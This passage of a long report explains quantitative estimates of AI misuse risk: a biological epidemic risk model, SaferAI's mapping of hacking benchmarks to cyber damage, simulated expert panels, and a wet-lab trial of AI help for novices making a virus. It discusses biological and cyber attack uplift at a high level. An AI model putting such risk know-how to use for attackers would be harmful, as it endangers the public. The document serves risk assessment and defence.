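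The survey's 0.3% and Righetti's 0.15% are estimates of different risks. The survey includes laboratory accidents and attacks by any group, but sets a higher minimum number of deaths. Righetti reports having made the 0.15% estimate without knowing the survey's overall median, but the two estimates are not independent, because the survey's answers helped set several of Righetti's parameters.

### Can anyone put a number on something so rare?

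One objection is that events will hardly ever show such an estimate to be wrong. If the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15%, there is a 97% chance of seeing none in 20 years. If it is 1%, the chance is still 82%. Twenty years without an epidemic would therefore favour the lower figure only slightly. Past attacks are also a poor guide to the risk, because public records miss many plots. Righetti gives the example of the poison ricin, with about eight known incidents in the United States this century. Some specialists believe that more than ten people a year there intend to use it. Terrorism also comes in waves, so a long-term average may be a poor predictor of the next few years.

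Expert opinion has to fill the gap, and it varies widely. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists about a similar risk. The median estimate was 0.3% a year, but a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

Despite that spread, their estimates moved in the right direction and by a reasonable amount in response to trial results, both real and imagined. After a laboratory trial in which AI models helped novices less than most respondents had expected, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of answers narrowed. When they imagined a later trial in which a model made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median rose to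 0.7%. These changes don't show that the starting estimates were right, and the people who had predicted the trial best began with a median of 0.18%, not very different from the rest.

A third complaint is false precision. Numbers like 0.15% and 1.05% look like measurements, and people may quote them without the intervals. Even the intervals cover only uncertainty about the parameters, not mistakes in the structure of the calculation. Raising the rate at which novices overcome the practical obstacles from 26% to 50%, as Righetti's text suggests, raises the hand-calculated risk with the AI model from 1.1% to 2.0%. People estimating a long chain of probabilities may also treat the stages as independent and arrive at a total that is too low. One of Righetti's reviewers said, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

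Peppin and colleagues raised a more basic problem in December 2024, arguing that researchers lacked both a clear account of how AI would lead to biological harm and sound tests of whether it would. They wanted more precise threat models and realistic, well-controlled experiments, and warned against requiring assessments that lack a valid theory or method. If the evidence for the six numbers is weak, the risk estimate calculated by multiplying them is weak too.

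Righetti's main reply is that developers and governments have to decide about safeguards whether or not the evidence is good. A decision to do nothing also rests on a view about how many people would try and how many would succeed, and leaving out the numbers makes that view harder to challenge. An explicit calculation lets a critic change one assumption and see how the estimate changes, and Righetti published an interactive version for that purpose. The report also partly provides the precise threat model that Peppin and colleagues asked for, although it can't supply the missing experiments.

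This reply justifies doing the calculation, but not relying equally on all its results. The relative increase in risk is more reliable than the yearly risk because some of the most uncertain factors cancel. In the main scenario, the AI model does not change the chance that a release becomes an epidemic or the number of deaths, so errors in those two parameters affect both sides of the comparison equally. An error also cancels if it changes the share who would try by the same factor in all three groups. Righetti's estimates imply a sevenfold increase, and the reviewers' medians imply a sixfold one.

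A relative increase alone doesn't determine how much a safeguard is worth. If the risk without AI is 0.02% a year, the bottom of Righetti's interval, a sevenfold increase takes it to 0.14%, slightly less than the report's central estimate for a world without the AI model. The same increase from the top of the interval, 1.4%, takes it to almost 10%. Better laboratory trials would do little to show which end is closer to the truth, because much of the difference comes from the share of people who would attempt an attack. Righetti suggests that government agencies with private information have more ways to estimate that share more precisely than outside researchers do.

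## 2025: from benchmark scores to the cost of cyberattacks

Righetti's calculation starts from a trial with people, and such trials are slow and expensive. For cyberattacks, evaluators can get cheaper evidence from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that they can run on every new AI model and mark automatically. But a score of 55% on a set of hacking puzzles doesn't mean that a real attack has a 55% chance of success. In 2025, SaferAI asked security specialists what a given score would mean for a criminal's chances of success, and used their answers to estimate yearly damage in dollars.

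### What a solved puzzle is worth to a criminal

For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues began with a two-hour online workshop. ("Expert elicitation" here means collecting specialists' judgements, not bringing out a model's abilities.) They used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, from a few minutes to about 24 hours, which gives a rough measure of difficulty.

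In the scenario, a criminal group attacks a large American company. The experts considered only one step, whether the group succeeds in creating and deploying malicious software once it has tricked its way in. Professional forecasters had earlier estimated a 25% chance of success at this step without AI. For each of five Cybench tasks, the experts estimated the chance of success if the group had a language model that could solve that task but nothing harder.

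The workshop followed a version of the Delphi method, a procedure for collecting expert judgement that RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts first answer alone and write down their reasons, which keeps the most confident speaker from swaying the others. They then consider each other's answers and arguments and answer again. In SaferAI's version, the discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings, not to force agreement, and the researchers average the second answers. The experts had 15 minutes for each task and worked in two separate groups, which came to very different conclusions.

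| Hardest task the AI model can solve | Fastest human team | More worried group | More sceptical group | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

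The best AI models of the time could reliably solve puzzles that took the fastest team up to about half an hour. Murray and colleagues concluded that such models raised the criminals' chance from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%.

The second range does not show how the experts split. On the hardest task, three answered 70%, 70% and 75% and the other two both answered 38%, so nobody gave the average figure of 58%. Those with higher estimates reasoned that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Those with lower estimates replied that a real operation involves many messy problems at once, unlike a puzzle, which is a single, tidy one.

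The estimates for the three hardest tasks come from only five people. Nine experts attended, two left halfway through, and the researchers discarded the answers of two more who had misread the question. The five opinions are also not independent, because each expert heard only the arguments in their own group. One sceptic wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard the puzzle was to whether it resembled a real network. Some participants also felt that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had pushed their estimates upwards.

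### From one step to a whole attack

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which SaferAI published in December 2025, extends the idea to complete attacks in six steps.

1. **Choose scenarios.** The researchers combine types of attacker, target and attack. Their lists allow 560 combinations, so they keep the ones that are realistic, common in the past and likely to change with AI.
2. **Split each scenario into factors.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a success. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 "tactics".
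3. **Set the baseline risk.** Police reports, security companies' data and past cases supply a value for each factor without AI, and a specialist reviews them. To test this review, the researchers gave one specialist a list of twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified. The specialist objected to all three.
4. **Choose indicators.** Each factor gets the benchmark whose tasks seem most relevant to it.
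5. **Estimate the uplift.** Experts say how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. "Solve" here means succeeding more than nine times in ten.
6. **Combine the factors.** A computer simulation turns the experts' ranges into a range for yearly damage.

The fifth step takes the most work. For each factor and level of difficulty, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. A scenario with ten factors and five levels requires 50 such answers from each expert, followed by a second round. To reduce the work, SaferAI leaves out attack steps at which attackers already succeed at least 85% of the time, since AI can't improve those much.

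### Small gains multiply

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each attempt a four-step attack 20 times a year. The table shows what happens if an AI model improves every factor by a fifth.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 24 |
| Success at step 1 | 50% | 60% |
| Success at step 2 | 40% | 48% |
| Success at step 3 | 50% | 60% |
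| Success at step 4 | 60% | 72% |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| **Success at all four steps** | 6.0% | 12.4% |
| **Successful attacks per year** | 120 | 358 |
| **Damage per year** | $60 million | $215 million |

Seven gains of 20% multiply the damage by 1.2^7, or about 3.6, though no single gain looks alarming. Errors in the estimated gains multiply in the same way. If each factor's true gain is 10%, yearly damage rises only to $117 million, and AI adds $57 million of damage instead of $155 million. Few experts could say with confidence whether a gain is 10% or 20%.

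SaferAI, like Righetti, uses Monte Carlo simulation to include these uncertainties in the final figure. It gives each factor a range instead of a single number, draws random values from those ranges thousands of times, and uses the resulting totals to estimate how probable each level of damage is.

Suppose the step probabilities in the right-hand column are exact, but the number of groups, the attempts and the damage per attack each have a 90% interval from a third of the stated value to three times it. If all three were at the top of their intervals, the total would be 27 times too low. Random draws rarely put all three there at once, so the 90% interval for yearly damage is narrower, from about $32 million to $1.4 billion. (This assumes lognormal distributions, like the one Righetti used for deaths.)

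SaferAI takes all the values in each repetition from one expert, chosen at random. If that expert expects AI to help attackers at every step, the repetition uses their pessimistic estimates for every factor instead of mixing them with other experts' estimates.

### Nine kinds of attack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Besides Cybench, they used BountyBench, which tests models on 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. They compared the baseline with two levels of AI capability. The "current" level, from late 2025, meant scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. At the "saturated" level, a model can solve every task in both.

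At the current level, estimated yearly damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional rise in phishing by amateurs. Estimates were higher still at the saturated level. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attackers, and in others it mainly raised their success rate or the damage they did. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

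SaferAI had kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so "seven of nine" does not estimate the share of cyberattacks that AI makes worse. The two exceptions, in which estimated damage fell, are also doubtful. They were espionage by states and ransomware attacks (which lock up data and demand payment) on large companies. One reason given for the fall was that AI tools would hinder the attackers, but skilled attackers would stop using a tool they found unhelpful.

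The other reason is statistical. The report compares averages, which depend heavily on the top of a range, and the estimates with AI often had narrower ranges than the baseline. In the invented example, if the three uncertain factors could each be too high or too low by a factor of two instead of three, the average damage would fall by a third, even if every central value stayed the same.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine took part. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no fixed upper limit.

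Some answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert gave a value for one factor that was a third of the baseline, apparently having ignored the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Experts should give wider ranges when their best guesses are far from the group's average, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range averaged only 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08.

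### Language models as experts

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five security specialists with different backgrounds and having it answer as each one. A human specialist then checked the answers for implausible values.

SaferAI could compare the simulated experts with human experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences also multiply, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did and, unlike the humans, did not become less certain about more advanced AI. They sometimes predicted less help from a model that could solve harder tasks, which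 makes no sense if that model can also solve all the easier ones.

Murray and colleagues therefore warn that the simulated results may all be too low. Nobody knows whether the humans were closer to the truth, but a cautious reader should not treat the results for the eight simulated scenarios as upper limits.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated panels more thoroughly in *Scalable Delphi*. (Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's cyber report.) They first had the panels predict an AI agent's score on a cyber benchmark from other agents' scores, because they could check those predictions. Panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by only about 4 to 6 percentage points on average. But the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Predicting one score from many similar ones is also much easier than predicting what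 criminals will do.

They also used language models to repeat both of the studies SaferAI had run with people. On the questions from the March workshop, GPT-5.1 differed from the more worried group by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. On the ransomware scenario, the model panels again matched the humans fairly well on probabilities and less well on counts. This time, Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than the humans did of how many attackers and attempts AI would add, so language models don't always give low estimates.

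One disagreement came from the wording of the question. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and the average payment is $550,000. The question was about the $550,000, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of the two numbers, $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. The best argument for simulated experts may be that researchers can find and fix such a mistake quickly, since reassembling a human panel would have taken weeks.

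The same study points to a weakness in SaferAI's panel, which is that five personalities played by one model give something closer to one opinion than to five independent ones. Changing the described personality moved a first answer by 2.4 points on average, while changing the language model moved it by 4.8. After the simulated experts exchanged arguments, the gap between personalities shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4.

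### Does a benchmark stand for a real attack?

The sceptics at the March workshop doubted that solving puzzles is good evidence that a model can run an attack, and SaferAI largely agrees. Murray and colleagues suggest that the greatest uncertainty may come from not knowing which measurements matter, and that building more puzzles of the same kind won't reduce it.

For the December report, SaferAI considered 24 cyber benchmarks and kept two. It rejected many of the others because they consist of multiple-choice questions or use a language model as the marker. Neither remaining benchmark tests whether a model can deceive people, yet the largest estimated increase was in phishing, which depends on deception. The simulated experts justified this estimate by pointing out that existing models can write personalised emails and gather information about targets. Their reasoning is sensible, but it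 comes from general knowledge about AI, and a change in either benchmark score would be weak evidence of whether phishing had become more dangerous.

The method also represents a model's abilities by a single task, the hardest it can solve, although real models fail some easy tasks and solve some hard ones. And if evaluators have done too little to bring out a model's abilities, its score will be too low for every factor in every scenario, so averaging across scenarios can't remove the error.

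Trials with people would give more direct evidence, but researchers can't recruit a state's hackers for one, and a trial can test only AI models that already exist. SaferAI chose benchmarks partly because experts can say in advance what a higher score would mean.

That advantage ends once models can solve the hardest task, because a model that only just solves it gets the same risk estimate as a far stronger one. SaferAI chose benchmarks on which models still did badly, but scores can rise quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half by late 2025.

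Progress in 2026 was faster still. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the AI Security Institute twice had to revise its estimate of how fast cyber abilities were growing. SaferAI's "current" results are therefore out of date. Its saturated results probably describe today's models better, but the human experts were least certain about those. Moving to a harder benchmark would require asking the experts every question again, because their answers are tied to particular tasks.

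### When one factor changes another

Like the milestone method, SaferAI's calculation multiplies the chances of success at successive steps, and it asks experts for each chance on the assumption that the attacker has completed the step before. Alternative routes are harder to handle. If an attacker can try two routes and needs only one to work, the method calculates the chance of success as

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂).

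If two routes each have a 30% chance of success and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51%. But if the same defence blocks both routes, the second adds nothing and the chance is still 30%.

The assumptions outside the steps are a larger problem. The calculation treats the number of attackers as independent of their success rate, although a more profitable crime should attract more criminals. It also keeps defences fixed, although companies that lose more money will spend more on security and can use AI themselves. SaferAI acknowledges both simplifications. The first lowers the estimate and the second raises it. Links between factors also widen the range of outcomes. In the invented example, if the three uncertain quantities always rose and fell together, the 90% interval would run from $8 million to $5.8 billion, instead of from $32 million to $1.4 billion.

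*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares SaferAI's method with its main rival, from *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). The rival method sets limits on acceptable risk using a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. SaferAI also uses a simple Bayesian network. A fuller one could include the links missing from SaferAI's and update its estimates as evidence arrives, but the same few experts would have to supply more numbers for each added link.

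Another way to allow for reactions is to ask experts about the final outcome. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, experts estimated the chance that an attack by a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. When they assumed that a certain AI ability was widely available, their median answer roughly tripled, and their median estimate of expected yearly damage from worms rose two- to fivefold. An expert who answers such a question can take account of defenders, profits and anything else that seems relevant, but a critic can't see which of these drove the answer. Asking the same experts to estimate both the parts of the calculation and the total would show where the calculation leaves something out.

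Neither approach works well for attacks that have never happened, because multiplying a baseline of zero attacks still gives zero. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page describes a July 2026 report on catastrophic attacks on the American power grid, which would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far. SaferAI's ranges describe uncertainty about average damage, and SaferAI suggests modelling rare, extreme losses separately.

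### Publishing numbers that nobody should act on yet

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but they think the results can help with relative questions, such as which kind of attack to defend against first. Even that is optimistic for the eight scenarios with simulated experts, because changing the width of a range was enough to turn an increase into a decrease.

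They argue for publishing anyway, much as Righetti does, because specific numbers let experts find out exactly where they disagree. Two people who both expect AI to increase cybercrime "significantly" may mean very different things, and neither can be proved wrong. The March workshop supports this argument. Its most useful result, more than the average of 58%, was the discovery that experts disagreed about whether puzzles resemble real attacks, which researchers can investigate.

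SaferAI also points to nuclear power, where regulators moved from describing risks to estimating their probabilities. Jackson and colleagues trace that change to a 1975 American reactor study, but they note that engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, while nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI system.

Companies may not be able to wait for better methods. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define it. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and report no consensus on what the state of the art is.

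Regulators would also need to decide how large an increase is too large. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) calculate how much AI would have to increase cybercrime to add $1 billion or $10 billion in yearly damage. The answer depends on the current total, and *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, GovAI's summary of their report, notes that existing estimates vary widely. An extra $10 billion is a 10% rise if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, but if it costs $1 trillion, the rise is 1% and would be very hard to detect.

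SaferAI proposes checking its estimates by publishing predictions before uplift trials begin, or by comparing its scenarios with records of real attacks. In one of its ransomware scenarios, for instance, each group carries out many more attacks once AI models can solve all of BountyBench. Security companies should be able to see such an increase, but working out its cause would be harder because AI models and criminals' habits are changing at the same time.

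Insurance claims offer a partial check on SaferAI's estimates. *AI is reshaping cyber risk, but H1 2026 losses still trace to human error*, a report by the cyber insurer Resilience, found that AI was making phishing and other deception much more effective. That fits SaferAI's finding that phishing would see the largest rise. The most striking AI attacks of those six months, including a ransomware operation that ran without a human operator, did not appear in Resilience's claims. But one insurer's customers are not typical of all victims, and its claims can't show what losses would have been without AI, which is the comparison needed to test SaferAI's estimates.

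## June 2025 to November 2026: the laboratory trial with 153 novices

The trials and calculations described so far did not measure laboratory work. RAND and OpenAI marked written answers, and Righetti had to guess how many science graduates could make a virus with a model's help. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, an American non-profit organisation then called Panoplia Laboratories, paid 153 novices to spend eight weeks in a laboratory, about half of them with AI models and the rest without. Righetti is one of the study's two senior authors.

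The novices with AI models did no better on the main measure than those without. Some people took this as proof that written advice can't replace practical skill, and others replied that the models of 2025 weren't good enough.

### How the trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes five tasks: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid (micropipetting), growing human cells (cell culture), assembling DNA (molecular cloning), producing a virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production form the "core sequence", which stands in for the work of making a virus from its genetic code. Active Site used a harmless virus that can't multiply by itself and kept the tasks separate, so the results of one did not feed into the next.

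None of the participants had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about four in five studied science or engineering. They attended 39 four-hour sessions. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The control arm could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked on the devices and on the network. Its members could read online forums but not post questions. The treatment arm could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before random assignment. Cheating seems to have been rare. Four of the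 76 people in the control arm reported occasional use of AI, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

Active Site registered in advance that its main measure would be the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Marcus had asked for a single, pre-registered test like this after OpenAI's first trial. The assessors who tested the samples didn't know which participants had used AI, because two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed those from the two arms.

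The team did change some details. For example, after the trial had ended, it cut the amount of virus that counted as a success to a fifth of the original figure. The analysts did not yet know which participants were in which arm, so nobody could have chosen the new figure to favour one arm.

### The results

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
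|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.79 (0.24–2.62)** |

Five people completed the core sequence with the internet alone, and four completed it with AI. The analysis includes the 25 participants who dropped out or missed too many sessions.

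The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where the AI arm succeeded more often, about six days sooner on average, and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger (80% against 63%) and significant (p = 0.025).

These p-values make the evidence look slightly stronger than it is. Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests, which check only for a benefit, and a test that also allowed for harm would roughly double the p-values. They also did not correct for testing several tasks, reasoning that each task reflects a different skill. That is fair in a search for danger, but it means the cell culture result is a lead for the next trial to follow up, not proof.

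### Why nine successes settle so little

A trial's statistical power is the chance that it will find a significant difference if a real one of a given size exists. For two arms with true success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each arm for 80% power is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Suppose AI doubles the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. The bracket is then 0.176 and the squared difference is 0.00436, which gives about 320 people per arm. Active Site had 76 people in one arm and 77 in the other. Its one-sided test lowers the requirement to about 250 per arm, which is more than three times the size of either arm.

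The planners expected 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the core sequence. With 75 people per arm, the trial would have had 90% power to detect a gap that large. But cloning was much harder than they expected. A pilot and simulations had suggested that 58.5% of people would complete it without AI, and only 18% did.

Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, a rise from 6.6% to about 12% in the share of novices who finished. The chance was 73% for an odds ratio of 3, a rise to about 17%. A trial like this would therefore usually fail to detect the effect of an AI model that nearly doubled the number of novices able to finish.

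The main result is only weak evidence against AI doubling the success rate. If AI has no effect, the underlying success rate that best fits the data is 5.9% in both arms. If AI doubles the rate, the best fit is 3.9% without AI and 7.8% with it. The observed result is about 2.6 times as probable under no effect as under a doubling, so someone who began by considering the two equally likely would lower their probability of a doubling from 50% to about 28%.

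### What the trial does rule out

The upper end of the interval for the risk ratio is 2.62, so the data are hard to reconcile with an AI model that triples a novice's chance of completing the core sequence. The interval for the absolute difference runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. This excludes both the gain of nearly 22 points in the trial's planning assumptions and the 10-point gain in Righetti's main risk scenario, although that scenario concerned science graduates and a virus as complex as influenza.

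However, the trial can't exclude the planners' risk ratio, which was 40.4/18.8, or 2.15. The two findings are consistent because the success rate without AI was about a third of what the planners had assumed, so doubling it would add few percentage points. The absolute gain matters more for calculating yearly risk, as long as the trial's baseline resembles the real-world one. If real attackers had more time or skill than these students, their baseline would be higher and it would be safer to use the ratio.

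The trial also gave the first good measurement of the baseline. Five of 76 people with almost no laboratory experience completed all three core tasks in 156 hours using only search engines, videos and textbooks. The 95% interval for that rate is about 3% to 14%. Righetti, writing about the trial for METR, counts this among its most useful results because experts had disagreed widely about what novices can do.

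The trial does not show that 6.6% of students could make a dangerous virus. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified the cloning task, and never asked anyone to connect the tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials, do the cloning without that simplification, connect the tasks, and hide the work.

### Getting more out of the data

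Far more people succeeded at the separate tasks than at the whole sequence, so the results of the separate tasks provide more information about whether AI helps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis. It estimates each participant's skill and assumes that the effects of AI on the different tasks are related, so results from the other tasks help estimate the effect on a task with few successes.

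For a typical task of this kind, the analysis estimates a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, even though fewer people finished it with AI than without. This reversal comes from the assumption that the tasks are related, which lets the many successes at cell culture outweigh the few people who completed the whole sequence.

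This is a sensible way to use sparse data, and several versions of the analysis gave similar pooled results. But Hong and colleagues chose the method after seeing how few people had succeeded, and the tasks may be less alike than it assumes. Cloning was the only task at which the AI arm did worse, and it also depended most on computer work.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, discusses why AI seemed to help with most single tasks but not with the whole sequence. It says that the chance of completing the sequence is the product of the chances for the three tasks, and that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can change the result a lot. But multiplying the rates in the table gives about 1% without AI and 2% with it, far below the observed 6.6% and 5.2%. As with the milestone method for AI agents, the product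 is right only if each rate is measured among those who passed the earlier stages. People who are good at one laboratory task tend to be good at the next, and participants could start virus production only after succeeding with their cells.

Hong and colleagues also split the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The share was larger in the AI arm at 21 of the 22 steps, all but the last step of cloning. (Active Site's summary has 16 of 17.) These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also reached the first four, so a few capable people can put their arm ahead at several steps. A separate analysis of each task, which counts only how far each person got, gives a probability of 81% to 96% that AI helped.

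Getting further could matter for an attacker who has more than eight weeks, since someone stuck at a late step may eventually finish. It could also mean that AI gets people started faster on a plan that won't work. Participants in the AI arm asked for their first cloning materials sooner than those in the control arm, but they were no more likely to arrive at the correct ones.

### What forecasters had expected

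Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted them in the survey by Parry and colleagues.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Implied risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.79** |

The virologists did worst because they expected far too many novices to succeed in either arm. There were only 17 virologists, so the gap between them and the other forecasters might be chance. Their forecasts look better on the trial's main question, which was how much AI helps. They expected a modest relative difference, close to the pooled estimate of 1.42, whereas the superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate.

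The forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Estimates of the chance that novices could make a virus fell by much more. This makes sense, because the trial was direct evidence about novices' skill, while the risk of an outbreak also depends on laboratory accidents, skilled attackers and how many people would try.

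The forecasters also predicted the results of a repeat of the trial. Their median for the AI arm was 7% with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. Half of them put the 2026 figure between 6% and 7.5%. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 1.3% when they assumed instead that half of the participants completed the core tasks.

### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

In December 2025, two months before Active Site published its results, Los Alamos National Laboratory reported a much smaller trial in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1. The work took three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

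On the first attempt, one of the five people without AI got through all three days, compared with three of the five with it. If AI had no effect, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After the second attempt, the totals were three without AI and four with it. A chemical test then detected the protein in the samples of two people without AI and three with it.

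Staff also helped volunteers who got stuck, so these success rates don't describe people working alone. The observers' findings are more useful. In an early version of the pilot, volunteers used a chatbot with vision and speech, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the machines didn't have. Switching to o1, which gave written instructions, seemed to solve this, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

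The Los Alamos researchers doubt that anyone can run such trials for every new model. They suggest running a few large ones, finding exactly where AI helps or misleads people, and turning those points into tests that evaluators can repeat on later models. Active Site had kept its participants' chat logs and notebooks, which made a similar approach possible.

### What the transcripts revealed

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, and RAND reviewed those records and published their findings on 6 November 2026 in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans). They began with a part of the cloning task that needs no laboratory skill. Before starting at the bench, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. A model that could read the sequences should have been able to make both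 choices for them.

In the original analysis, almost everyone appeared to have succeeded. Of the 60 people in the AI arm who asked for materials, 56 had asked for the right ones. But many had also asked for wrong ones, so Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see which pieces each person had used in their last attempt.

| People in the AI arm who | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
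| asked for any materials | 60 | 60 |
| chose the right pieces of DNA | 56 | 33 |
| also chose a method that could work | not counted | 29 |
| completed the cloning task | 12 | 12 |

In the recount, 31 of the 60 had no chance of success on their last attempt, regardless of their practical skill. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with the 21% implied by the original count. Practical skill looked like the main obstacle in the original count because 44 people were counted as having the right materials but failing.

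The transcripts show that much of this came from the models, which frequently gave wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had already found, on a smaller scale, that the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most and cope much better with badly written prompts. They expect future trials to find more uplift.

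If correct advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI arm (32%) would have completed the cloning task, compared with 18% in the control arm. This estimate is optimistic, because people who chose the right pieces were probably more careful than the rest. It is also uncertain, because the 41% is based on only 29 people. The gain would have been smaller for the core sequence, which also includes virus production. Only 14 people in the AI arm succeeded at that, so better cloning advice alone could have raised the core sequence's completion rate from 5% to 18% at most.

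The recount also needs a comparison with the control arm, where fourteen people completed the cloning task without AI and also had to choose the pieces of DNA. If an equally large share of that arm chose wrongly, the models failed to help but did no harm. That share also affects how much a better model would change the trial's result, because correct advice helps only people who would otherwise have chosen wrongly.

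### Bad advice, unpractised hands or poor prompts

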